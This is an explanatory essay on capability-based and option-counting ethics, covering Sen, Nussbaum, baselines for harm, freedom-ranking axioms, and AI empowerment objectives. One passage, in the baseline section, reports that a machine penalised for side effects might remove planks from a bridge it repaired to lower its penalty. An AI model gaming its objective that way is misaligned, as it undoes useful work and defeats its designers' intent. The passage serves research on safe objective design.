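# Judging actions by their effect on people's intelligence, options and capabilities

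## What it means to judge an act by people's abilities

Most moral theories that judge acts by their consequences judge them by their effect on welfare, meaning how happy people end up or how far they get what they want. A smaller group judges acts by their effect on what people are able to do. The best known is the capability approach of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which is about what people are able to do and be. Other writers count the options open to a person, measure in bits how much control a person has over future states (the technical sense of "empowerment"), or care most about whether people become more intelligent. This work comes partly from ethics and development economics and partly from robotics and AI research, where designers wanted an aim for machines with no fixed task or no information about what the people around them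 want.

An affected agent is anyone who can act and whose situation an act changes. An act that helps an affected agent in one of these ways often helps her in the others too, so the theories are easy to confuse. An invented case shows how they differ.

### The stranded traveller

A traveller's car has broken down beside a river. Two towns on her side are within a day's walk of her and of each other, along signposted roads. Two more are just as close on the far side, but the bridge is missing its planks. She wants to sleep in the nearest town tonight. A passing helper has one free afternoon and can drive her to that town, repair the bridge, or teach her to read maps.

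| What the helper does | Where she sleeps tonight | Towns where she could be tomorrow night | Routes she plans correctly, out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | By the road | 2 | 3 |
| Drives her to town | In town, as she wished | 2 | 3 |
| Repairs the bridge | By the road | 4 | 3 |
| Teaches her to read maps | By the road | 2 | 8 |

The drive is the best act if we judge by the result she achieves, the repair if we judge by her options, and the lesson if we judge by her intelligence, though route planning is only a narrow stand-in for intelligence. Three observers could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what the helper should do, because each judges by a different column.

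The ranking also depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future we count effects. The lesson adds no towns over one day, since anyone can follow a signpost. But over ten years of travelling, a woman who reads maps well may reach many more places than one bridge would let her reach, so even someone who only counts options might favour the lesson.

### Results, options, capabilities, intelligence

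A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. The drive gives the traveller the functioning of being in town tonight. An *option set* is the list of alternatives a person can choose from at a given moment. The repaired bridge expands the traveller's option set from two towns to four.

A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, meaning that the person is able to take it and not merely allowed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but cannot, because her nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. Similarly, new planks let the traveller reach two more towns only if she can walk that far. Someone who counted her options from a road map would credit the helper with two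 towns even if the traveller had a broken ankle.

A more careful count of options would correct for the ankle and so come close to a measure of capability. But counting options only requires telling the alternatives apart, whereas a capability is always described in terms of something a person might do or be. The encyclopedia gives the example of a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid. The second brand gives the shopper one more option, but this is irrelevant to an assessment of her health care unless one of the brands affects her health. A person's *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings open to her, so it also shows which good things she cannot have together.

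People can also have the same functionings but different capabilities. Sen illustrates this with fasting and starving. Two people may eat equally little, but the one who is fasting could eat if she chose. A record of their nutrition alone would not show this difference.

The role of intelligence is less settled. The encyclopedia lists it, along with reading skill, metabolism and physical condition, as a personal "conversion factor", a trait that determines how much a person can get out of her resources. Roads and bridges are environmental conversion factors. A capability theorist would therefore judge the map lesson and the repaired bridge by the same standard, and prefer whichever gives the traveller more real opportunities of the kind that matter. Someone who values intelligence itself would choose the lesson even if the traveller never left home again.

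### End, means or stand-in

"Ability matters" can mean three different things. It can mean that ability has *final value*, which is value for its own sake. It can mean that ability is a *means* to welfare. Or it can mean that ability is a *proxy* for welfare, something to measure instead of welfare because the two usually go together.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, some consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone, hold that the right act maximises a combination of happiness and capabilities. They value capabilities in themselves, so they consider a disability bad even when it causes no pain or loss of pleasure. The entry supports this view with the intuition that freedom is valuable even when it makes people anxious, and even when it is freedom to do something they do not want to do, such as leave their country. Hedonists, who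 think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, reject this view, but they can still accept that ability is a means to pleasure or a decent proxy for it.

Suppose the helper repairs the bridge, but the traveller never crosses it, never thinks about it and is no happier for it. She has still gained something if ability has final value, but nothing on this occasion if ability is only a means. If ability is a proxy, the count of towns she can reach is misleading in this case, and the remaining question is how often that happens.

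Means and proxies differ most when people try to increase them. A proxy can predict happiness accurately even if raising it makes nobody happier. If people in regions with many roads were happier only because rich regions can afford both roads and doctors, the number of towns within reach would predict happiness rather well, but building another road would not make anyone happier.

Differences between people cause a further difficulty. The capability entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that money and other resources are reliable proxies for opportunity only if everyone is equally able to turn them into opportunities. The same opportunities can also matter more to some people than to others. Access to four towns, for example, may transform a pedlar's life but mean nothing to a hermit.

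The claims also need different kinds of support. Surveys and experiments could in principle settle whether ability leads to welfare or goes along with it. But people have to argue about the claim that ability has final value using cases like the unused bridge, because no survey could refute it, and reactions to those cases differ.

### A standard of right action and a rule for deciding

A *standard of right action* is an account of what makes an act right, while a *decision rule* is a method for choosing what to do. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act before performing it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such practical objections fail because they do not clearly distinguish the standard from the rule.

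Bentham did not expect people to run through his calculus of pleasures before every moral judgment, and the other classic utilitarians, Mill and Sidgwick, made similar concessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism offers two analogies. A golfer's ball obeys the laws of physics although she computes no forces, and an investor judges an investment by its total return but does best to buy an index fund. Some critics object that a standard loses its force if nobody consults it when deciding. The usual reply is that people can still use it to choose between decision rules and to improve them as they learn.

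Ability can serve as the standard for judging acts or as a guide for choosing them. Someone whose standard is happiness may still decide by asking which act leaves people more options, particularly when she knows little about what would please them. It is also possible to use ability as the standard without ever measuring it, relying on maxims such as "teach children to read".

The technical proposals are mostly decision rules. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that if one does not know what to do, "a good rule of thumb" is to seek more status, power, money and control. That advice concerns one's own power, but a helper is dealing with someone else's. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead design an objective for an AI system that chooses its actions by their effect on people's power to reach whatever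 goals they might have, without any beliefs about the goals they do have. A machine could do a great deal of good by following such a rule even if power had no final value. Equally, if the rule were too hard to compute, that would not be an argument against using ability as a standard for judging acts.

### Compared with what?

To measure an act's effect on people's abilities, we need a *baseline*, which is the situation we compare the outcome with. Choosing a different baseline can change whether we judge the act to be good or bad.

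Suppose the traveller could reach eight towns this morning, but a rising river will cut her off from all but two by nightfall if nobody acts. The helper shores up one bridge, which leaves her with four. With the same effort, he could have shored up a different bridge and left her with six. She ends up with four fewer towns than she had this morning, two more than if he had done nothing, and two fewer than if he had done the best he could. So his work looks harmful, helpful or substandard, depending on the baseline.

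Norcross (2008), in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility*, argues against using a person's state before an act as the baseline, though it is perhaps the most natural choice. In the example, a dying patient is in growing pain. The best available drugs slow its growth, but even with them he will suffer more later than he does now. Giving him the drugs is the best thing anyone can do, even though he is worse off afterward than before.

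*What it means to suffer harm* defends this baseline while conceding that it is the most unpopular account of harm. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, finds it more plausible than a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, though not sufficient alone. Both works are about what it is to suffer harm, which is a narrower question than whether somebody acted well. The traveller has suffered a loss since this morning even if the helper deserves her thanks. Norcross's case seems decisive for judging the helper.

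Norcross objects to the obvious repair, which is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had not performed the act. In his example, a woman faces ten buttons numbered from 0 to 9. Each button kills the number of people shown on it, and if she presses none, ten people die. She hates humanity and presses 9. The only alternative she considered was pressing nothing, so without her act one more person would have died, and by this test she did something good. Since pressing nothing is doing nothing, the example also counts against using inaction as the baseline.

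That leaves comparison with the best available alternative, which makes pressing 9 plainly bad. But by the same comparison, someone also acts badly if she rescues nine of the ten people trapped in a burning building, one trip at a time, and then stops, exhausted and burned, when she could just have managed a tenth trip. Few people would call what she did bad.

Norcross concludes that no single baseline fits every case. On his view, an act is good if it is better than the "appropriate alternative", which the conversation about the act helps determine. Suppose a father's will leaves his son half the estate. The will counts as harming the son if people are discussing the whole estate he expected, but as benefiting him if they are discussing how little he deserves. This account fits ordinary speech well but is less useful for settling disputes, because Norcross doesn't explain in detail how a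 conversation selects the alternative, and two people may each insist on a different one. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account of harm against him.

Engineers face the same problem, and they have to choose a baseline explicitly because they must write it into a program. Some of them penalise a machine for its side effects, the changes it makes that its task did not call for. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a simulated world for testing this, notes that if the baseline is the starting state, every natural change counts as a side effect, so the machine would be penalised for the rising river. If the baseline is what would have happened had the machine done nothing, the machine may have a reason to undo its own good work. After repairing the bridge, for example, it could lower its penalty by taking the planks off again.

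*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures side effects by which states a machine can still reach, and notes that "doing nothing" may itself be destructive. A car on a bend will leave the road if the machine driving it does nothing, and if the machine's acts are compared with that crash, it can do a good deal of damage without being penalized. Following the road would be a more sensible baseline, but according to the paper, such baselines are hard to define without reference to the particular task. A figure for an act's effect on ability therefore means little unless its author states the baseline.

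### Counting in bits

Several of the formal measures count options on a logarithmic scale, in *bits*. A free choice between two equally reliable outcomes is one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another, so four options make two bits and eight make three. In general, *k* options make log₂ *k* bits. A person with a single option has no choice, which is zero bits.

The measure of a person's abilities is the number of different outcomes she can bring about, which may be much smaller than the number of actions open to her. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent has a hundred possible actions, but they all have the same result as far as it can perceive, so it has no control and scores zero. Reliability also matters. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, and a choice between two sure outcomes is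 worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. A bridge that held only every other day would therefore add less to people's power than a sound one.

The logarithm is practical because it turns independent choices into amounts that can be added. If the traveller can choose between two towns and, separately, among four trades, she has eight combinations. The choice of town gives her one bit and the choice of trade gives her two, for a total of three bits.

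Measuring options in bits also builds in a judgment about value. Two extra towns add one bit for someone who had two, but only about a third of a bit for someone who had eight. In the flood, a plain count made the loss since morning (four towns) twice as large as the gain over doing nothing (two towns). In bits the two are equal, because going from eight towns to four loses one bit and going from two to four gains one. Choosing a unit therefore means deciding how much a person's first few options matter compared with her later ones. Measuring in bits also doesn't account for whether any of the towns is worth visiting.

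### Where the views part

People who would all judge the helper by ability still disagree about which of the four changes to measure, and about whether a gain in ability counts if it never improves anyone's experience. They also disagree about how to treat bad abilities. On one definition in the capability literature, the power to kill or pollute is as much a capability as the power to read, and the repaired bridge may let a gang of thieves cross as well as the traveller. Some would subtract an option that the traveller would rather not have, while others would count it like any other. A count of towns would not include the theft if the planks were taken from a neighbour's barn without his permission.

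The bridge serves a whole valley and the lesson serves one woman, so comparing them requires deciding how to add up abilities across people and years. Heitzig and Potham make this choice explicit. One parameter sets how strongly to protect the people with the least power, others set how much the future counts, and different settings can favour different acts.

People also disagree about the more basic question of why anyone should judge acts by people's abilities at all. The helper can see that the bridge is down, but he cannot foresee what the traveller will want in ten years or what will make her happy then. Some take this as a good reason to judge him by what he does about the bridge. Others reply that how repairing it would affect her life is as hard to foresee as the effects of anything else he might do.

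## Sen and Nussbaum on what people are able to do and be

Sen began looking at abilities because of a puzzle about equality, which had little to do with how hard effects are to foresee. Egalitarians want people to be equal in some respect. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argued that welfare and resources, the respects most often proposed, miss part of what people need. He later developed this focus on abilities into a general account of how well people's lives are going, and Nussbaum developed it into a list of things that every government owes its citizens.

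### Why neither happiness nor income will do

Sen's test case is a man with a physical disability who gets half as much utility (happiness, or satisfied desire) from any given income as a second man, who is very easy to please. Sen gives no other figures, but suppose the two men have 100 units of money to divide and utility rises with the square root of income, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

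Utilitarians want the largest total utility, so they move money until the next unit would do equal good for either man. That happens when the disabled man has 20 units and the other has 80. The disabled man is then worse off in two ways, because he has less money and gets less utility from each unit. Sen's objection concerns people who are both badly off and expensive to help. He doesn't claim that utilitarians always give disabled people less, since they would give a disabled person more if extra money helped him more than anyone else.

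A second rule, leximin, judges a distribution by the utility of the worst-off person and uses the next worst-off to break ties. It reverses the shares, giving 80 to the disabled man and 20 to the other. Sen objects that leximin ignores how much people gain or lose and how many people are affected. It ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, and it puts one worst-off person ahead of a billion others.

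A third proposal, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to compare people by their "primary goods", the things he thinks every rational person wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. A disability does not change how many of these a man has, so each man gets 50.

Sen then changes the example so that the disabled man is cheerful by nature and, at equal incomes, exactly as happy as the other man, although extra money still does less for him.

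| Rule | Disabled man's share if he is less happy | His share if he is cheerful by nature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest sum of utility | 20 | 20 |
| Leximin | 80 | 50 |
| Equal primary goods | 50 | 50 |

None of the rules now gives him anything extra for his disability. If we still think he has a claim to help with getting about, the claim must rest on something other than his happiness or his goods. Sen suggests that it rests on "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, find clothing and shelter, and take part in community life. He accuses Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" about goods, because Rawls counts goods and ignores what they do for people.

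The argument depends on that "if", because someone who thinks that only happiness matters can answer that a man as happy as his neighbour needs no help. Sen's example gives her no reason to change her mind. It is more persuasive to people who already feel that the man has a claim to help and then find that their theory can't account for it. Sen himself called equality of basic capabilities only a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality, and he said that his criticisms of the other theories would stand even if readers rejected the idea.

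### From goods to a capability set

Sen formalized the idea in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). His bicycle example from *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) shows the steps. A bicycle is a good, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. A person who can ride can use it to get about. Getting about is a functioning, and it may or may not please her.

In symbols, person *i* has a bundle of goods *x*ᵢ, chosen from the set *X*ᵢ of bundles within her reach. A function *c* turns the bundle into its characteristics, *c*(*x*ᵢ), which are the same whoever owns the goods. She then uses them in some way *f*ᵢ, chosen from the set *F*ᵢ of ways of using things that are open to her. The result is a list of functionings:

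*b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ))

Her capability set *Q*ᵢ contains every list *b*ᵢ that she could reach with some *x*ᵢ in *X*ᵢ and some *f*ᵢ in *F*ᵢ. People can therefore differ both in the goods they can get and in what they can do with them, but an income figure reflects only the first difference.

Two invented neighbours, Tom and Leila, each have 60 a week left after rent. Eating well costs each of them 30, and heating a flat costs 20. Tom can take the bus into town and back for 10. Leila uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps, so she needs an adapted taxi, which costs 40.

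| Combination | Cost to Tom | Cost to Leila | Within a budget of 60? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eats well, warm flat | 50 | 50 | Both |
| Warm flat, gets to town | 30 | 60 | Both |
| Eats well, gets to town | 40 | 70 | Tom only |
| All three | 60 | 90 | Tom only |

Leila can afford each of the three functionings on its own, so a questionnaire with a separate question about each would show no difference between her and Tom. They differ in the combinations they can have. Tom has eight and Leila has six, counting each single functioning and the choice to have none. A bus ticket has the same characteristics for both of them, but no *f* in her *F*, meaning no way she can use the ticket, gets her into town.

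Either an extra 30 a week or ramps on the buses would give her all eight. The formalism doesn't determine which is better. The ramps would also help other passengers, while she could spend the money on something else.

Sen (1999), in *Development as Freedom*, treats poverty as a lack of basic capabilities rather than low income, and would therefore count Leila as poorer than Tom. He adds that disability usually makes money harder to earn as well as to use, so real differences tend to be larger than the one between these neighbours.

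Tom and Leila are easy to compare because Tom's set contains everything in Leila's and more. If Leila could do something that Tom could not, we would have to decide how much each functioning matters. Sen does this with a separate valuation function, *v*ᵢ. *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes a passage from *Commodities and Capabilities* in which he writes that only such a function can turn a list of functionings into a single measure of well-being. In 1979 he suggested that the weights could come from widely shared preferences and a society's own conventions, and he accepted that they would vary between cultures. Scoring whole sets, rather than single lists, raises further problems about how to count options.

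### Fasting and adapted preferences

Sen's comparison of fasting with starving bears on how to value the set of combinations a person can choose from. Sen thinks a woman who is fasting would lose something if her kitchen were locked, even if she didn't intend to eat. If we valued the set only by the combination she chooses, we would count no loss. According to Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, Sen considers both the set a person chooses from and the act of choosing important for their own sake.

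The difference between the two women can also be described as a difference in functionings. The fasting woman is going without food when she could eat, which the starving woman cannot do. Sen calls functionings described in this way "refined". Describing them this way somewhat weakens the argument for valuing capability separately, since a sufficiently detailed list of functionings now includes the choice. But drawing up that list still requires finding out what people could have done.

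Sen's 1979 example of the cheerful man led to a broader argument, now known as the argument from adaptive preferences. How satisfied people are depends partly on what they expect. People who have gone without something for years often stop expecting it, and may stop wanting it, because constant disappointment is hard to live with. They can then be fairly satisfied and still badly deprived, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how much help they need.

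Sen supports this with a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in Singur near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, even though Sen considered them an especially deprived group. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala who did heavier work than the men for less pay and put up with this as the way things were.

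The survey is weaker evidence of adapted desires than it seems, because it records only what women told an interviewer. Some may have known they were ill but learned not to complain. Their answers would then be unreliable, but they would not show that the women's desires had adapted. Either way, the argument counts against using satisfaction as a proxy for need, but it does not establish that capability is valuable for its own sake. Someone who cares only about how lives feel from the inside could accept the argument and look for a better way to measure feelings.

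### Ten capabilities or no list

Sen gives examples of capabilities but has always declined to draw up a complete list. Nussbaum lists ten. The first three are life, bodily health, and bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault. Three more concern the mind: using one's senses and imagination, forming emotional attachments, and reasoning about how to live. The rest are ties to other people, a relationship with animals and nature, play, and some control over one's political and material surroundings. She sets a threshold for each and holds that a just state must secure at least that much of all ten for everyone. A surplus of one does not make up for a shortfall in another, so a government could not justify denying its citizens the vote by giving them excellent health care.

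Nussbaum places adequate food under bodily health and moving freely from place to place under bodily integrity. If Leila can reach the threshold for one only by falling below the threshold for the other, she suffers an injustice whichever she chooses, even if she is content. The state owes her the opportunity to have both. If she had that opportunity and chose to fast or stay at home, Nussbaum would have the state leave her alone.

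In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) accepts lists drawn up for a purpose, such as a study of hunger. He objects to a single, final list that theorists draw up without public discussion, partly because the right list depends on its use and partly because discussion can change people's minds about what matters. Nussbaum replies that her list is open to revision, and that she keeps its entries abstract so that each country can fill in the details. She also thinks that Sen needs to say which freedoms matter most, because otherwise he has no settled answer to a majority that sees no need for women to own property.

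The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns asks who is entitled to write the list. In her view, a philosopher's list and a democratic assembly's list could match word for word and still differ in legitimacy, because only the assembly's list comes from the people it will bind. She proposes that researchers draft a list, check it against the literature and other lists, explain and defend their method, and then put the result up for debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* covers this procedure as part of the debate over lists.

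If long deprivation shapes what people want, it also shapes what they ask for in a public discussion, so Sen's remedy relies on judgments that he gives us reason to distrust. Nussbaum avoids this problem, but her list remains one philosopher's proposal, however sensible, until people of many religions and philosophies endorse it, as she hopes they will. I would guess the dispute matters least for food, shelter and safety, which appear on almost everyone's list, and most for entries such as play or living with other species.

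### Benefits that are neither goods nor capabilities

In his paper *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, which borrows Sen's title, the philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted Sen's criticism of both welfare and goods but thought "capability" was the wrong name for what lies between them. Food gives a person the ability to feed herself, nourishes her, and may please her. A baby is nourished without exercising any ability, because someone else feeds it. Cohen called what goods do for people, apart from any pleasure they bring, "midfare", and complained that Sen failed to distinguish nourishment from the ability to feed oneself.

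Sen answers in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) that being well nourished is a functioning, so his framework already covers the baby. He also defends a broad use of "freedom", under which people are freer if the authorities clear their district of malaria, because they can then live without the disease, as they would choose to, even though they did not remove it themselves. Cohen (1994), in *Amartya Sen’s Unequal World*, saw "fresh nuances" in the book that were designed to accommodate and deflect its critics.

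Sen's reply does count the benefit, but for babies and anyone else who cannot choose, it relies only on their functionings, not on their capability set. The word "ability" then covers good things that happen to people as well as things they can bring about. A measure of how much control people have would rate the malaria case quite differently.

Richard Arneson, who thinks egalitarians should equalise people's opportunities for welfare, made a different objection in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). Everyone has a vast number of capabilities, most of them trivial, so we need to weight them. If the weights come from the person's own preferences, we are measuring how far she could satisfy those preferences, which is her opportunity for welfare. If they come from somewhere else, we are ranking ways of life by a standard she may reject. Arneson also has an answer to the case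 of Jayamma. He counts the preferences a person would have after thinking clearly with full information, and a woman who thought this way might well want equal pay.

Sen can reply that many comparisons don't need exact weights. Leila's set is smaller than Tom's under any weights that give some value to eating well and getting to town. He ranks two sets only when reasonable people's weights produce the same ranking. Nussbaum accepts the second half of Arneson's dilemma but limits its consequences, because her standard covers only what governments must guarantee and leaves the rest of life to the individual.

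Neither reply helps much with the comparisons in between, where weights matter and people disagree. There is some evidence that ordinary people don't separate goods, functionings and utility as sharply as the theories do. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark surveyed South Africans about what makes a good life. He concludes that the three overlap more than Sen implies, but that the capability approach is a better framework than utility or resources.

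### Does the approach judge acts?

Robeyns describes Sen and Nussbaum's approach as a framework for assessing individual well-being and social arrangements, and Qizilbash points out that it contains no view of which acts are right. So we have to add a principle to judge whether an act is right, including whether the helper at the river should repair the bridge.

The most obvious rule is that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as the outcome of every alternative, judged only by people's capabilities. Qizilbash calls this "capability consequentialism". The rule has a problem when some outcomes can't be ranked. Suppose a helper can repair a bridge, teach a map lesson or do nothing. The repair and the lesson both have better outcomes than doing nothing, but neither outcome is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Then neither outcome is at least as good as the other,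 so neither act is right. Sen's work on rational choice suggests requiring only that no alternative be better, which would allow the helper to do either.

Sen would still reject capability consequentialism, because he thinks that how an outcome comes about matters too. Qizilbash adapts one of Sen's examples. Women tend to outlive men when both are treated equally. In one society with equal treatment, a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71. In another, discrimination against women brings both figures to 74. The two figures add up to 148 years in each society, but the second divides the years more equally, so anyone who looks only at the amount and distribution of capability must prefer it. Sen prefers the first because nobody there loses years to discrimination.

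*Human Rights and Capabilities* makes a similar point with the example of a woman who has decided to go out for the evening. If somebody forces her to go out, she does what she wanted to do, but that person has still wronged her. Sen therefore counts the acts and processes that led to an outcome as part of it. A candidate who wants to win an election fairly, for example, wants an outcome that includes how the election is won.

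In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Sen proposed a "goal rights system", in which the fulfilment and violation of rights count directly in judging how good a state of affairs is, and that judgment then guides the choice of acts. Utilitarians, by contrast, value rights only for the welfare they produce, while some other philosophers treat rights as constraints that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences.

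Sen's main example concerns Ali, a shopkeeper in London whom a racist gang plans to beat up that evening. His friend Donna hears of the plan, but the police won't believe her. She can find out where Ali is only by breaking into the room of a man named Charles and reading a message there. If rights are strict constraints, she must not break in, because she would violate Charles's rights, while only the gang would violate Ali's. If only welfare counts, the gang's enjoyment counts too, and if the gang is large enough, its enjoyment could outweigh Ali's pain. In a goal rights system, the beating is a far worse violation than the break-in, so Donna should break in.

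Sen treats some rights as rights to a capability, such as being able to move about without being attacked. *Rights, goals, and capabilities* finds this definition too loose because it doesn't specify what kind of right is involved. Ali's right to move about might require only that other people leave him alone, or it might require someone to protect him.

This example is easier than most because the two violations are so unequal. In a harder case, Donna could save two innocent men from beatings only by beating up a third just as badly. If only the number of violations matters, she should do it. Sen avoids this conclusion by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is judging, so that Donna may regard a state in which she is the attacker as worse than a bystander would. This brings the theory closer to ordinary moral judgment, but it means giving up a single ranking of outcomes for everybody.

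Nussbaum has a different reason for not judging acts in general. She wants people of many faiths to be able to accept her list of ten capabilities, and she notes that many religious citizens could support it without believing that the right choice always maximises the good. She calls her view a "cousin of consequentialism" because she judges a political situation by how people actually fare. Her approach sets duties for governments and leaves most private conduct to people's own moral views.

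### London and Heidari on AI systems

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, do use the approach to judge particular acts by which an AI system changes someone's situation. They keep most of Sen's notation, but they use *c*ᵢ for the person's traits, where Sen used *c* for the characteristics of goods, and add *s*ᵢ for the society she lives in. In Leila's case, *c*ᵢ includes her wheelchair use and *s*ᵢ includes the steps on the buses.

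They set two conditions that an interaction must meet to be permissible. The first uses thresholds like Nussbaum's. If a person has a way of living that meets every threshold, the interaction must leave her with at least one. The second uses her own considered values. A plan is "maximal" if no available alternative is better by those values, and for each maximal plan she had before the interaction, she must have one at least as good afterwards.

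Suppose a dispatch program raises Leila's taxi fare from 40 to 50, and she can no longer both heat her flat and get to town. If the thresholds cover only food and warmth, the program meets the first condition, because she can still have both. But if seeing friends in town is part of a good life for her, the program fails the second, because being well fed at home doesn't make up for not seeing them.

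An interaction that meets both conditions is only potentially permissible. To count as assistance, it must also improve her access to the basic capabilities or advance her own plans. London and Heidari call anything less a weak benefit. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone, which for many people changes nothing important. A system that helps an older woman with early cognitive decline plan and cook her meals may let her keep living independently.

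They also allow some interference for a person's own good. In their example, a man distracted by conversation steps onto the wrong train and his friend pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose, the man doesn't realize it is the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm does him little harm. Injuring him to keep him off the train would not be justified.

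The second condition looks too strict for ordinary competition. If two applicants both want the only job of its kind more than any other, a hiring system that picks either of them seems to close off the other's best plan, and it is hard to believe that every possible choice is wrong. The conditions also compare a person's situation before and after the interaction, and Norcross's example of the dying patient is an objection to that baseline. London and Heidari could avoid this problem by counting only the changes the system causes, but they would then need to establish what would have happened without it.

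## Whether more options are better in themselves

Anyone who scores Leila's whole capability set has to decide what the combinations she did not choose are worth. The simplest proposal is to give every option the same value and count them. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) distinguishes the final value of freedom of choice, its value in itself, from its value as a means. Few people deny that more choice tends to help people get what they want. People disagree about whether it also has final value, and about whether counting options could measure that value.

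### Carter on freedom and money

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has value whatever the particular options are. He distinguishes a freedom's *specific* value, which depends on what it is a freedom to do, from its *non-specific* value, which it has simply as freedom. The freedom to worship has specific value to a believer because of what worship means to her. If freedom had only specific value, people would have reasons to want particular freedoms but no reason to want more freedom in general.

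Carter compares freedom to money. A woman with savings may want to buy concert tickets, but she also values the money because she can spend it on whatever she later comes to want. Her tastes and convictions will change, so she has a reason to want options now even though she cannot say which ones she will be glad to have. Mill and Hayek made a similar argument for whole societies, whose members learn from one another's experiments in living.

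In this argument, freedom is a means, so the argument doesn't show on its own that freedom has final value. The comparison with money also suggests a limit. Savings have general value because they can buy many kinds of things, and a voucher good only for fifty brands of mustard would not have that value. Ignorance about the future is therefore a good reason to want many different options, but a very weak reason to add one that is nearly the same as those already available.

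There is also a political reason for leaving the worth of options out of the measure. A government that ranks its citizens' liberties by importance takes sides between their ways of life. Garnett, who writes on how to rank sets of liberties neutrally, calls it natural to think that a neutral ranking would avoid contentious claims about which liberties matter more. A plain count of options seems to avoid such claims.

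### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that just three axioms imply ranking option sets by the number of options they contain. Here *A* ≽ *B* means "option set *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*", ≻ means "more freedom" and ∼ means "the same freedom".

- *No choice.* All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice: {*x*} ∼ {*y*}.
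- *Monotonicity.* Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets, or taking a shared option away from both, does not change how they compare. If *x* is in neither set, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}.

Only one transitive ranking (one where *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C* imply *A* ≽ *C*) satisfies all three axioms. Under that ranking, *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options.

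Ways of getting home illustrate the proof. The first axiom gives {walk} ∼ {train} and {cycle} ∼ {bus}. By independence, adding cycling to both sides of the first relation gives {walk, cycle} ∼ {train, cycle}, and adding the train to both sides of the second gives {train, cycle} ∼ {train, bus}. Hence {walk, cycle} ∼ {train, bus}, although the two sets share no options. The same steps work for any two pairs.

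To compare three options with two, we start from {bus, boat} ≻ {bus}, which holds by monotonicity. Adding the train to both sets gives {bus, boat, train} ≻ {bus, train}. Since {bus, train} offers the same freedom as {walk, cycle}, it follows that {bus, boat, train} ≻ {walk, cycle}. Repeating these steps one option at a time covers sets of any finite size, without considering how good any of the options are.

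Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this ranking. They called counting "naive" and took their theorem as a reason to give up one of the axioms, independence. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms one by one and blamed the first. If we assume only that a second option never reduces freedom, instead of assuming that it always increases it, the only possible rankings are the count and one on which all sets are equal. If we also stop assuming that sets compare the same way after we remove a shared option from both, the only new possibilities are counts with a ceiling, on which extra options add freedom up to some number *k* and nothing after that. As long as all single options are equal, every ranking that remains is some kind of count.

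### Three terrible options and two good ones

Sen objected to the first axiom. He argued that if he wants to walk home from the office, it would be absurd to say that he is just as free when he may only hop home on one leg as when he may only walk. The objection becomes more serious with larger sets. Counting options implies that a prisoner who may choose between hanging, burning and drowning has more freedom than a graduate with two job offers she would love.

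One can defend counting options by separating the amount of freedom from its value. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) holds that preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is, but not how much of it she has. The prisoner would then have more freedom than the graduate, and it would be worth much less. This is consistent, but it makes the count far less useful for judging acts, because somebody deciding whether to help the prisoner or the graduate wants to know what their options are worth to them.

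The obvious fix is to consider the quality of the options, and the simplest way to do this is to rank each set by its best option. The graduate then comes out ahead. But the other options in a set then add no value, including the fasting woman's unlocked kitchen, so this ranking gives up the idea that having a choice is worth anything apart from the option chosen.

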